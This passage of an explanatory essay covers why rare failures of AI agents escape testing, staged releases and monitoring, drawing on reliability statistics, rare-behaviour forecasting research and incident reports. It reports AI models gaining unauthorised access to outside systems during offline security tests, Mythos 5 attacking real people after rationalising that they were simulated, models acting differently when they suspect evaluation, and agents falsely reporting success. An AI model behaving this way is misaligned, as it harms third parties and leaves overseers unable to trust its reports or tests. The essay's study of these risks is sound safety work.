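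In this example, one change in 200,000 has an undetected severe defect, so an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen changes would almost certainly find none. The company could instead plant severe faults in a test copy and count how many its checks catch. If they caught 95 out of 100, that would support the 5% miss rate, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

Severe cases can go undiscovered even when detailed records exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to run without internet access. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth because it had overlooked the set of transcripts that contained it. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts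 and found no others as severe. Four incidents are too few to reliably estimate what share of severe cases goes undetected.

A failure rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Anthropic deliberately made the second search very broad, and many of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to break into anything. The shop could similarly make its agents look safer by counting every file they read as an action.

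### What a clean test record can prove

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be above zero. A common way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company needs about three million clean trials. If one trial fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total. The shop's agents would take 60 days to reach three million actions, and if the shop switched to a new model in that time, it would, strictly speaking, have to start again.

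Engineers ran into this limit long before AI agents existed. In the early 1990s, a common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a program met such a requirement. They considered an observer with no earlier knowledge of the program who sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t is then

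R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

A program needs less testing if there is already good reason to trust it, so Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of that trust. One source is the development method's record. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next will also be reliable is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. Mathematical proof is another source, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence increases confidence, but not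 enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures grew 3.7-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Each fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

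In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, concluded that testing cannot feasibly show that such software is reliable enough. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also examined a program whose failure rate fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as its developers removed bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written programs and taking a vote doesn't solve the problem, because showing that they rarely fail together takes just as much testing.

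The safety standard IEC 61508 accepts that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Agents are easier to test than flight computers in some ways. Few companies need a failure rate of one in a billion, and a company can run thousands of test tasks at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing a system that receives only one input a month could take just 16 days, if each test took a tenth of a second. But they added that someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If a person spent ten minutes checking each of three million code changes, they would need about 250 years of full-time work. Automatic tests are much faster, but they miss silent failures. If they catch only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean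 trials doubles to about 6/n. If they can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, clean trials provide no evidence about it, no matter how many are run.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

The 3/n rule uses only whether each trial failed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close it came to failing. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce different outputs. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that the model's output shows a particular behaviour. For a coding agent, the query could be a task and the behaviour deleting a live database. A task that leads to deletion once in 10,000 runs would look safe after a single run, but its elicitation probability is 0.0001.

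Much of the danger often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, meaning those most likely to produce a harmful response. Jones and colleagues therefore try to forecast Q(n), the level of elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but a company that expects a million queries wants to know Q(1,000,000).

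The method first converts each elicitation probability p to a score, which spreads out the very small probabilities:

ψ = −log(−log p)

It then takes the ten highest scores in the test. For each, it estimates S, the share of all queries that score higher, and fits a straight line:

log S = aψ + b

Extending this line to S = 1/n gives a forecast of the score that one query in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

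The last step converts the score back to a probability:

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Jones and colleagues print the third formula with a minus sign in front of b, but the previous line of their derivation requires a plus. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three distributions, one of which, the Gumbel, gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect the Gumbel, but it remains an assumption.

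For example, suppose a test shows that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −19.5, and extending it gives the following forecasts:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
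| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 15 |

The riskiest of 100 queries fails with probability 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 fails with probability 10⁻⁴. Each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds, so the riskiest of a million would fail about one time in 15. Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably show no failures.

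The forecast also gives the chance that anything goes wrong in deployment. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk, and they calculate it by giving each query its own probability pᵢ and multiplying over all n queries:

Aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of n independent queries has the same probability p of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The total risk can therefore be high even when no single query is especially dangerous.

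### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from up to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability that the model being tested would produce one particular harmful sentence.

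Across all settings, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts of misuse that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. But the average miss across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

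A smaller experiment was more realistic. The researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each request, and checked whether they contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted when the riskiest request would succeed in more than half of its attempts. Another experiment, with no attacker, tested 100,000 different sets of the standing instructions developers use to adapt a model to a job. The model answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and the method forecast the highest probability of a bad choice. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is where forecasts are most needed.

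These results are encouraging for single answers from a chat model, but they don't show that the method works for coding agents. An agent may take hundreds of steps, compared with one for a multiple-choice answer, and can reach the same bad outcome in many ways. A company would have to run each task many times in a safe copy of its systems to measure an elicitation probability. The line also depends on only ten scores, so a few unusual queries can change it considerably. A forecast for billions of queries would go far beyond what Jones and colleagues checked, because the largest deployments in their experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test.

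### Rare outputs from ordinary-looking requests

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 well by brute force takes tens of thousands of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a single sample can miss. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

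To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then sample from the unsafe version and give each harmful answer a weight:

Weight = chance of this answer from the original model ÷ chance of it from the unsafe version

Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's risk. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each harmful answer. The estimate is then ½ × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. Their brute-force estimates used 10,000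 samples, which is too few to check the much smaller probabilities that the method also produces.

They also found that rewording a request can change its risk by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. For the riskiest of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning, it was 28%. If coding agents are similarly sensitive, a company that tests one wording of each task could seriously underestimate the risk from the wordings its staff use.

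Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen requests, and the forecasts were accurate. But they had split the rewordings at random, so the unseen requests were mostly new versions of questions already in the test, which probably made forecasting easier. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent an agent don't have, and it relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. The researchers tested it only on single answers, but they suggest extending it to longer exchanges by simulating the user's replies.

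### Training a model to fail predictably

Forecasts from the highest test scores can fail badly when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. Suppose one task in 100,000 always makes an agent delete data and no other task ever does. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 1% chance of including the dangerous one, and repeating each task 100 times doesn't change that. If the dangerous task is missing, every score is zero and there is no trend to extend. The PocketOS deletion may have been such a case, since it took an unusual combination of conditions.

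Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, separate this problem from two other sources of error in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The few highest scores vary by chance, which no training can remove entirely, and the true trend may curve away from the straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on real user prompts labeled toxic in a dataset, measuring the chance that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

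They propose changing the model so that the same forecast works better. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test and a simulated deployment, forecast the deployment's worst cases from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the error. In one experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. A few prompts were especially good at extracting it. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while the simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and made the worst leaks far less likely. In a simple game in which an agent had to avoid traps, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to play better did about as well.

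A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a version of the password experiment without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore normally block adjustments that would raise a risk score. Training can also make the score misleading, because a model that learns not to reveal the password in its first word might reveal it later in the reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several models for leaks and found none after training, compared with 388 before.

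The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and none of the experiments involved writing or operating software. For now, the work is better evidence of how forecasts go wrong than of a remedy companies could use on coding agents.

### Clusters, costs and recovery

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n applies only if actions fail independently, but one misunderstanding can affect many actions. Suppose the shop's agents still fail once in 100,000 actions on average, but failures come in batches of 100 because a wrong refund rule affects 100 orders at once. The average is still half a failure a day, but the chance of any failure on a given day falls from 39% to 0.5%. The shop could go for months without seeing a failure and conclude that its agents were much safer than they are.

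Clusters also weaken the evidence from tests. The agents in Mehta's bug-fixing experiment nearly always fixed a bug on all five runs or on none. Running 50 tasks five times each therefore gave information much closer to 50 independent trials than to 250, so n in the 3/n rule should be 50.

An average failure rate also doesn't show how much each failure costs. Suppose one agent makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 tasks and each costs $10, for a total of $10,000. Another makes 500 mistakes in the same number of tasks, but one of them destroys data worth $1 million. The second agent has half the error rate and does about 100 times as much damage. It would probably look like the better choice in a test of 1,000 tasks, because the test would have only about a 1% chance of including the expensive mistake.

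If an agent notices and repairs 90% of its errors, it completes the 1,000-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Agents do correct many errors as they work, especially those that produce an error message. But in FeatureArc they repaired only about 3.5% of the errors left over from an earlier stage, and at that rate they would still complete the 1,000-step task only about 38% of the time. Repair therefore removes mostly visible errors, and a larger share of those that remain are silent. It also can't help after an irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

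### When the model suspects a test

All of these methods assume that an agent will behave in deployment as it did in the test. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one setting to another. An agent's setting includes its instructions, tools and permissions, which can change from week to week. A short test can also miss problems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour of its Mythos Preview model appeared only in later internal use. Long tasks with network access had been hard to test in a short period.

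Unlike flight software, a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes testing harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure doesn't show that the model believed this or behaved differently as a result. But in peralice's small experiment, the related Fable 5.2 cheated far less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, so the effect on behaviour can be large.

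Suppose a company runs three million trials without a failure, and the model suspects a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the other 120,000 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from one in a million to one in 40,000. If the model behaves the same either way, all three million trials count and the bound stays at one in a million. The company can't choose between these bounds without measuring how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

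Developers have published little about how awareness of a test affects a model's behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the examination linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The 43% is consistent with UK AISI's 96%, because a model can consider that a situation may be a test without letting that thought shape a choice.

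A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the security test it was taking. In replays, the model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought that nothing was real. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion may explain the behaviour.

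### People make rare mistakes too

Human engineers also delete databases and misread requests, and nobody has tested them in three million trials. Even if an agent makes fewer mistakes per change than a person does, whether replacing the person reduces the harm depends on how much work the agent does, how quickly it works and how similar its mistakes are.

An engineer who makes 20 changes a month, 2% of them faulty, introduces a fault about every two and a half months. An agent that makes 200 changes a month with half that error rate introduces two faults every month. At the company where pull requests per developer doubled, the share of faulty changes would have had to halve to keep the number of faults the same. More changes may also bring more benefits, but users are still affected by the additional faults.

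The faster a worker acts, the more damage a mistake can do before someone stops it. Suppose a shop discovers after an hour that its refund rule is wrong. A clerk who handles 20 refunds an hour has made 20 wrong payments, while an agent that handles one a second has made 3,600.

Similarity among agents matters because a mistake is easier to notice when not everyone makes it. Suppose 100 clerks each have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule. On average one of them gets it wrong, and that clerk's refunds look different from everyone else's. If 100 copies of an agent all read the rule the same way, there is a 99% chance that they are all right and a 1% chance that they are all wrong, with no disagreement to alert anyone. The average number of wrong refunds is the same, but when the agents are wrong, they issue 100 times as many wrong refunds as a single mistaken clerk would. The difference is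 less stark in practice, because copies of an agent don't always agree and clerks who learn from the same faulty manual can all be wrong together.

Agents have advantages that could outweigh these problems in some jobs. A company can test an agent on the same task thousands of times before using it, which would be impractical with an employee, and can correct every copy at once. When work is frequent and reversible and its results are easy to check, a lower error rate may well mean less harm.

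Agents compare least favourably with human engineers on rare, irreversible mistakes. If one command in a million would destroy the company's data, an engineer who runs 100 commands a day would run about one such command in a career of more than 40 years. The shop's agents would reach a million actions in 20 days, so at the same error rate they would make about one such mistake in that time.

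## Why staged release and monitoring miss errors

Testing can't rule out rare faults, so careful companies also release software in stages. According to Google Cloud, the navigation app Waze estimates that staged releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. Faults still get through when they are too rare to turn up in a small trial or don't change anything the company measures.

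### How a canary passes or fails

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running live systems, treats a staged release as an experiment in which the new version (the canary) handles a small part of the traffic and the old version (the control) handles the rest. Software compares the two on a few measurements, such as the share of requests that fail and how long replies take. If the canary does about as well as the control, the new version gets more traffic. If it does clearly worse, the software pauses the release, rolls it back or alerts a person.

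Monitoring has to track the old and new versions separately during a staged release. If 5% of traffic goes to a new version that fails 20% of its requests, the error rate of the whole service rises by only about one percentage point, which can look like ordinary noise.

At Google, a shared service compares new software versions with old ones for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It runs a set of checks, such as whether the new version crashes significantly more often than the old one (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018, *Canary Analysis Service*). The service needs at least five minutes of data, and if any check fails unexpectedly, the release fails. Davidovič and Beyer estimate that it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages.

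The service also learns which check failures are normal for each program and ignores them, so someone who keeps retrying a rejected release can eventually teach it to accept a dangerous anomaly. Davidovič and Beyer expect people to do this less as they come to trust the service. An agent told to get a release out might need a fixed limit on retries.

Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, the guide to a widely used release tool, suggests a pass mark of 95 and recommends measuring response time, errors and saturation (how close the system is to its capacity). None of these would change if an online shop mistakenly charged $81 instead of $80. More measurements could help, but each one needs its own definition of acceptable behaviour. Response time means much the same thing for every service, while a correct price has to be defined by someone at the shop. Each added measurement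 can also raise false alarms, and Google recommends using no more than about a dozen.

### The blind spot in numbers

If a defect makes one request in 100,000 fail and the canary handles 10,000 requests, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%.

| Requests the canary handles | Chance that no request fails |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
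| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 0.01% |

If the full service handles 10 million requests a day, the same defect causes about 100 failures a day after release.

Even if the defect caused a failure in the canary, that wouldn't stop the release, because some requests always fail for other reasons, such as a lost connection. If 0.1% of requests normally fail, a canary of 10,000 has about ten failures, and four to sixteen would be normal, so one more wouldn't reveal the defect. The canary would have to handle about 40 million requests before the defect's 400 extra failures were twice the usual random variation in the 40,000 ordinary ones.

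Frequent releases make canaries more likely to miss rare defects. Google advises running one canary at a time, since overlapping canaries can distort each other's results, so a company that releases 20 times a day has to keep each canary short. Suppose the company handles a million requests a day and sends 5% of them to the canary. With one release a day, the canary gets 50,000 requests and has a 61% chance of missing a defect that affects one in 100,000 requests. With 20 releases a day, each canary gets at most 2,500 requests and the chance rises to 98%. The company could put several changes into each release to give each canary more traffic, but that would make it harder to tell which change caused a failure.

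### Faults that a larger canary doesn't reveal

More traffic doesn't help if the canary ends before the fault can occur. In March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the program kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful and repeated itself. In a five-minute canary, no session could have started on the new version and then sat idle for an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Users' complaints led to the fault's discovery, and Anthropic fixed it after 15 days. For changes that might make the model less capable, the company has since added gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a new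 version runs for a while before wider release.

Other faults appear only under particular conditions. On 29 May 2025 Google began a region-by-region release of code that added checks on customers' usage limits. According to Google's incident report, as quoted by Willison (2025), the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the release, so the staged release never exercised it. A policy change on 12 June triggered the fault. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* describes tens of thousands of outage reports about Google Cloud, Spotify, Discord and other services.

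Performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary release on a quiet night is unlikely to expose them. Even a canary release at a busy time may not produce the right conditions. On 23 April 2026, servers at one of GitHub's data centres began failing to look up the addresses of other services. GitHub (2026) traced the problem to a new traffic-balancing method that it had introduced in stages and that failed only under a specific pattern of load. The failures affected 5% to 7% of GitHub's traffic.

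Two minutes after those failures began, a much less visible fault started in GitHub's merge queue, which merges approved pull requests in order. When a group contained more than one pull request and the project used a setting that condenses each into a single commit, a later merge could undo the work of an earlier one. The merges went through without an error. GitHub (2026) counted 2,092 affected pull requests in 658 repositories, roughly 0.05% of the more than four million merged that day. A monitor that counted errors would have missed the fault even in a canary made up entirely of affected merges.

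GitHub opened an incident for the address failures after nine minutes. It took three hours and 45 minutes to start investigating the merge fault, according to the times in its *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026). The Stack (2026) reports that GitHub told customers the fault affected "correctness rather than availability", so its monitoring missed it and customers had to report it.

Slow damage to data can take much longer to find. *Data Integrity*, a chapter of an earlier Google book on running live systems, reviews 19 efforts to recover lost data. The hardest cases involved small amounts of corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live. A program that wrongly deletes ten records a minute removes 14,400 a day, but in a large database the loss may not stand out on any graph.

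The canary and the control usually share a database, which weakens the comparison further. If the canary writes bad records and the control reads them, both versions may get worse, and the difference between them stays small. Google therefore recommends checking metrics against fixed limits as well as against the control. A canary with 5% of the traffic can also damage shared data that all users depend on.

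### What rollback leaves behind

GitHub reverted the faulty merge code the same evening, which stopped further bad merges but left the existing ones in place. GitHub lost no data, because Git stores every commit, but the main versions of the affected projects were wrong and the company could not safely repair them all automatically. Developers had presumably kept adding work on top of the bad merges. The Stack reports that customers had to work out which changes had disappeared and merge them again. Ryan Oksenhorn of the drone delivery company Zipline wrote two days later that his company was still cleaning up.

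Restoring a backup rarely solves the problem cleanly either. Suppose the shop takes 5,000 orders a day and a defect puts the wrong total on 1% of them for ten days. Restoring a backup from before the release would remove the 500 wrong totals by erasing all 50,000 orders from those ten days. The shop instead has to keep its current data, find the 500 orders and recalculate each total, which is possible only if it recorded what went into each price. By then the wrong totals may also have affected tax reports, loyalty points and emails to customers.

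Extra live copies of the database don't protect against bad records, because the software that syncs the copies spreads those records too, often before anyone can isolate the problem. The longer the damage goes unnoticed, the harder a backup is to use, because, as Google points out, other records come to depend on the bad ones and the format of the data may change.

Repairing the damage can take far longer than fixing the code. On 20 April 2026 a fault stopped new issues (bug reports and requests) from appearing on GitHub's project boards. GitHub ended the main disruption in under five hours but needed another 14 hours to repair the boards. Rollback can also fail to stop an ongoing fault. When address lookups failed three days later, restoring the old configuration did not help, and GitHub had to restart the affected servers.

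### Gray failure

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, define a gray failure as one in which at least one application has problems with a system while the monitor that triggers repairs reports the system as healthy, so users are affected but no repair begins.

Huang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, describe a failure in the company's cloud service, Azure. Customers rent virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical ones. A faulty driver cut some of these machines off from the network, so customers couldn't use them. The monitor relied on a heartbeat, a regular signal that a machine is running. Each virtual machine sent its heartbeat to a program on the same physical computer, which relayed it without using the broken connection. The monitor therefore kept marking the machines as healthy until users complained.

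Many gray failures develop in stages. A program with a memory leak, for instance, gradually uses up the computer's memory. At first nobody notices, then the program slows down for users while still answering its health checks, and finally it crashes, which is the only stage a simple monitor detects.

Adding spare equipment can make this worse. Suppose a request needs answers from m servers, and each answer passes through one of n central switches at random. The chance that a particular switch handles some part of the request is

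1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

If a request sends messages to 100 servers, and each message goes through one of 20 switches at random, the chance that the request uses any particular switch is over 99%. One switch that silently drops data can therefore delay almost any request. If each switch has a 1% chance of silently dropping data at a given moment, a network with four switches has at least one faulty switch 4% of the time, and a network with 20 has one 18% of the time. Extra switches help when one stops completely, because traffic then goes around it, but traffic keeps going through a switch that appears to work.

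Huang and colleagues recommend measuring more than a heartbeat, sending test requests that imitate real use, and combining observations from many parts of the system. But a cloud company can't imitate everything its customers do, and too many test requests can overload a system that is already degraded. The problem has persisted, and seven years later Li and Huang (2024) presented new case studies from Azure in a conference talk, *Gray Failure*.

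Monitoring can also miss errors specific to systems built on language models. Web servers return the code 200 when they have handled a request successfully, and most monitoring counts a quick 200 as a success. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a case in which a program between the user and the model drops one of the user's messages. The model may then make up an answer to the incomplete conversation, while the monitoring still shows 100% success. *FailureAtlas* finds no established way to monitor whether a request keeps its meaning as it passes through the system, although engineers have decades of experience in monitoring whether a service responds.

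### Twenty-two silent incidents in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records such failures in unusual detail. Wu runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs collect and summarise material, and the assistant sends him the results through messaging apps. It uses language models from eight suppliers. The system runs unattended, and an AI agent helped build and maintain it, though it doesn't release software for a company. By the end of the study, it had 4,286 unit tests and another 827 checks on its code and settings.

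Over eight weeks from April to June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the assistant was failing while every automatic indicator was green. He sorted them into five classes by how the error had gone unnoticed.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code was right, but the machine or app behaved unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A messaging app folded messages longer than about 4,000 characters, changing what the user saw |
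| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, but the release process had put it in a fourth |
| Software hid the error or removed its cause | 5 | A used-up free quota reached Wu only as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| False content took the error's place | 4 | A model turned error messages into an analysis of a crisis |
| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | A new daily job passed its tests but never ran, because nobody had added it to the schedule |

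The program that couldn't find its file kept running without a filter for five days. Its tests passed because their sample files used the same wrong layout. The supplier's reply included the cause of the "502" message, but one program wrapped the reply in a general error, another passed on only that error's title, and the last reduced the title to a code and two words.

In one incident, the agent finished a task and wrote "task complete" in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The name looked like an ordinary one for notes, but the surrounding software reserved that file. If it contained any text, the model was instructed to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention, and another program removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the user received an empty reply to every message, although each program was working as designed.

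### How an error page became a platform crisis

The assistant has a nightly job called "dream", which looks for connections among about 290 notes. A language model first reads the notes in batches and picks out anything important, which the job saves. The model then reads all the saved findings and writes an analysis for the user.

One night, a note contained a malformed character from a web page. The program preparing a request to the model stopped halfway through writing it and sent the incomplete request. The receiving program rejected it with error 400, the standard code for an unreadable request.

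The failure was ordinary and the error message was accurate. But the job's logging function wrote its messages to the same output channel as its results, and the next program saved everything on that channel as findings. The findings filled up with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" (JSON is the request's format).

The model then received these lines with an instruction to find signals that linked different subjects. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a popular website for sharing AI models), which the assistant sent to the user as a routine insight. The crisis did not exist, and no test or alarm detected the error.

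Wu made several repairs and considers the decisive one to be a three-character change that sent the log messages to a separate channel. Removing the malformed character would have fixed that night's run, but the next error message would have entered the analysis the same way.

Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible". If the job had crashed, the user might have asked why the analysis was missing, but a false analysis gave no reason to ask. In another incident, the assistant stored a system alert in its chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model responded with an instruction to give a scheduling program access to the whole disk. An agent with authority to change settings could have granted that access itself.

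Simple programs can also cause such failures. When the model call failed in a weekly review job, a simple backup program sent out leftover headings as the review, and the status file wrongly recorded that the model had written it. The output looked plausible enough that the error went unnoticed for weeks.

### How long the failures stayed silent, and who found them

Wu reports failures that went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The lower figure can't be exact, because he also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. In the 60-day failure, the Mac's security settings blocked both the program making backups to an external drive and the tools Wu used to investigate. Those tools returned nothing, and the assistant recorded this as normal. Faults inside a single program were usually found quickly, while the longest-lasting ones came from the interaction between parts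 that each worked, such as a program and the operating system's permissions.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd, such as a summary that seemed shallow. That figure is rough because Wu calls the shares qualitative and the other ways of finding failures overlap with this one. Unit tests found almost none, but Wu chose only silent failures, and a fault that a test caught would never have become one. He now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output as a user would. That is practical for one person's assistant, but a company with millions of users could read only a sample.

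Wu also examined whether the assistant's 827 checks, or earlier versions of them, could have prevented the first 15 incidents. They would have fully caught none in advance and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. After adding new checks, Wu judged that they would block at least half of any repeat in 13 of the 15 cases.

The 0% depends on how the 15 incidents were selected, because any incident the checks had prevented would not be among them, so it doesn't show that the checks were useless before. The 87% is a judgment about future repeats rather than a count of repeats the checks stopped. Still, the two figures fit the idea that automatic checks mostly guard against problems somebody has already met or imagined.

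The study covers one system with one unusually attentive user, who is also its owner and the paper's author. Claude helped to build the assistant, write the incident reports and draft the paper, and nobody independent classified the incidents. The 22 incidents include only failures that were discovered, so there may have been others, some of them silent for longer than 60 days. The study is good evidence that such failures happen despite thousands of tests, but weak evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

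### Checking the final state

The most direct way to expose a false success is to check the result. Pang and colleagues found at MewDesign that a successful reply to a release request shows only that the server accepted the request. Once, the server accepted a request before the running version changed. Their release agent now checks the live system's version and health, and tries the system as a user would.

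Agents' own reports also need checking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that announces a refund of $686 when the database contains no such refund. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in which coding agents operate everyday apps, such false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. A database query can quickly check a report, but somebody has to specify which record each task should produce, and some results, such as a bank transfer, may take days to appear.

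Monitoring mainly catches missing actions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that a completion check caught all seven runs in which an agent had silently stopped early, while monitors of the agent's behaviour caught only one of three fabrications. These samples are small, but wrong actions are generally harder to detect because their records can look ordinary. If an agent refunds $668 instead of $686, a monitor needs an outside source for the right amount to detect the error.

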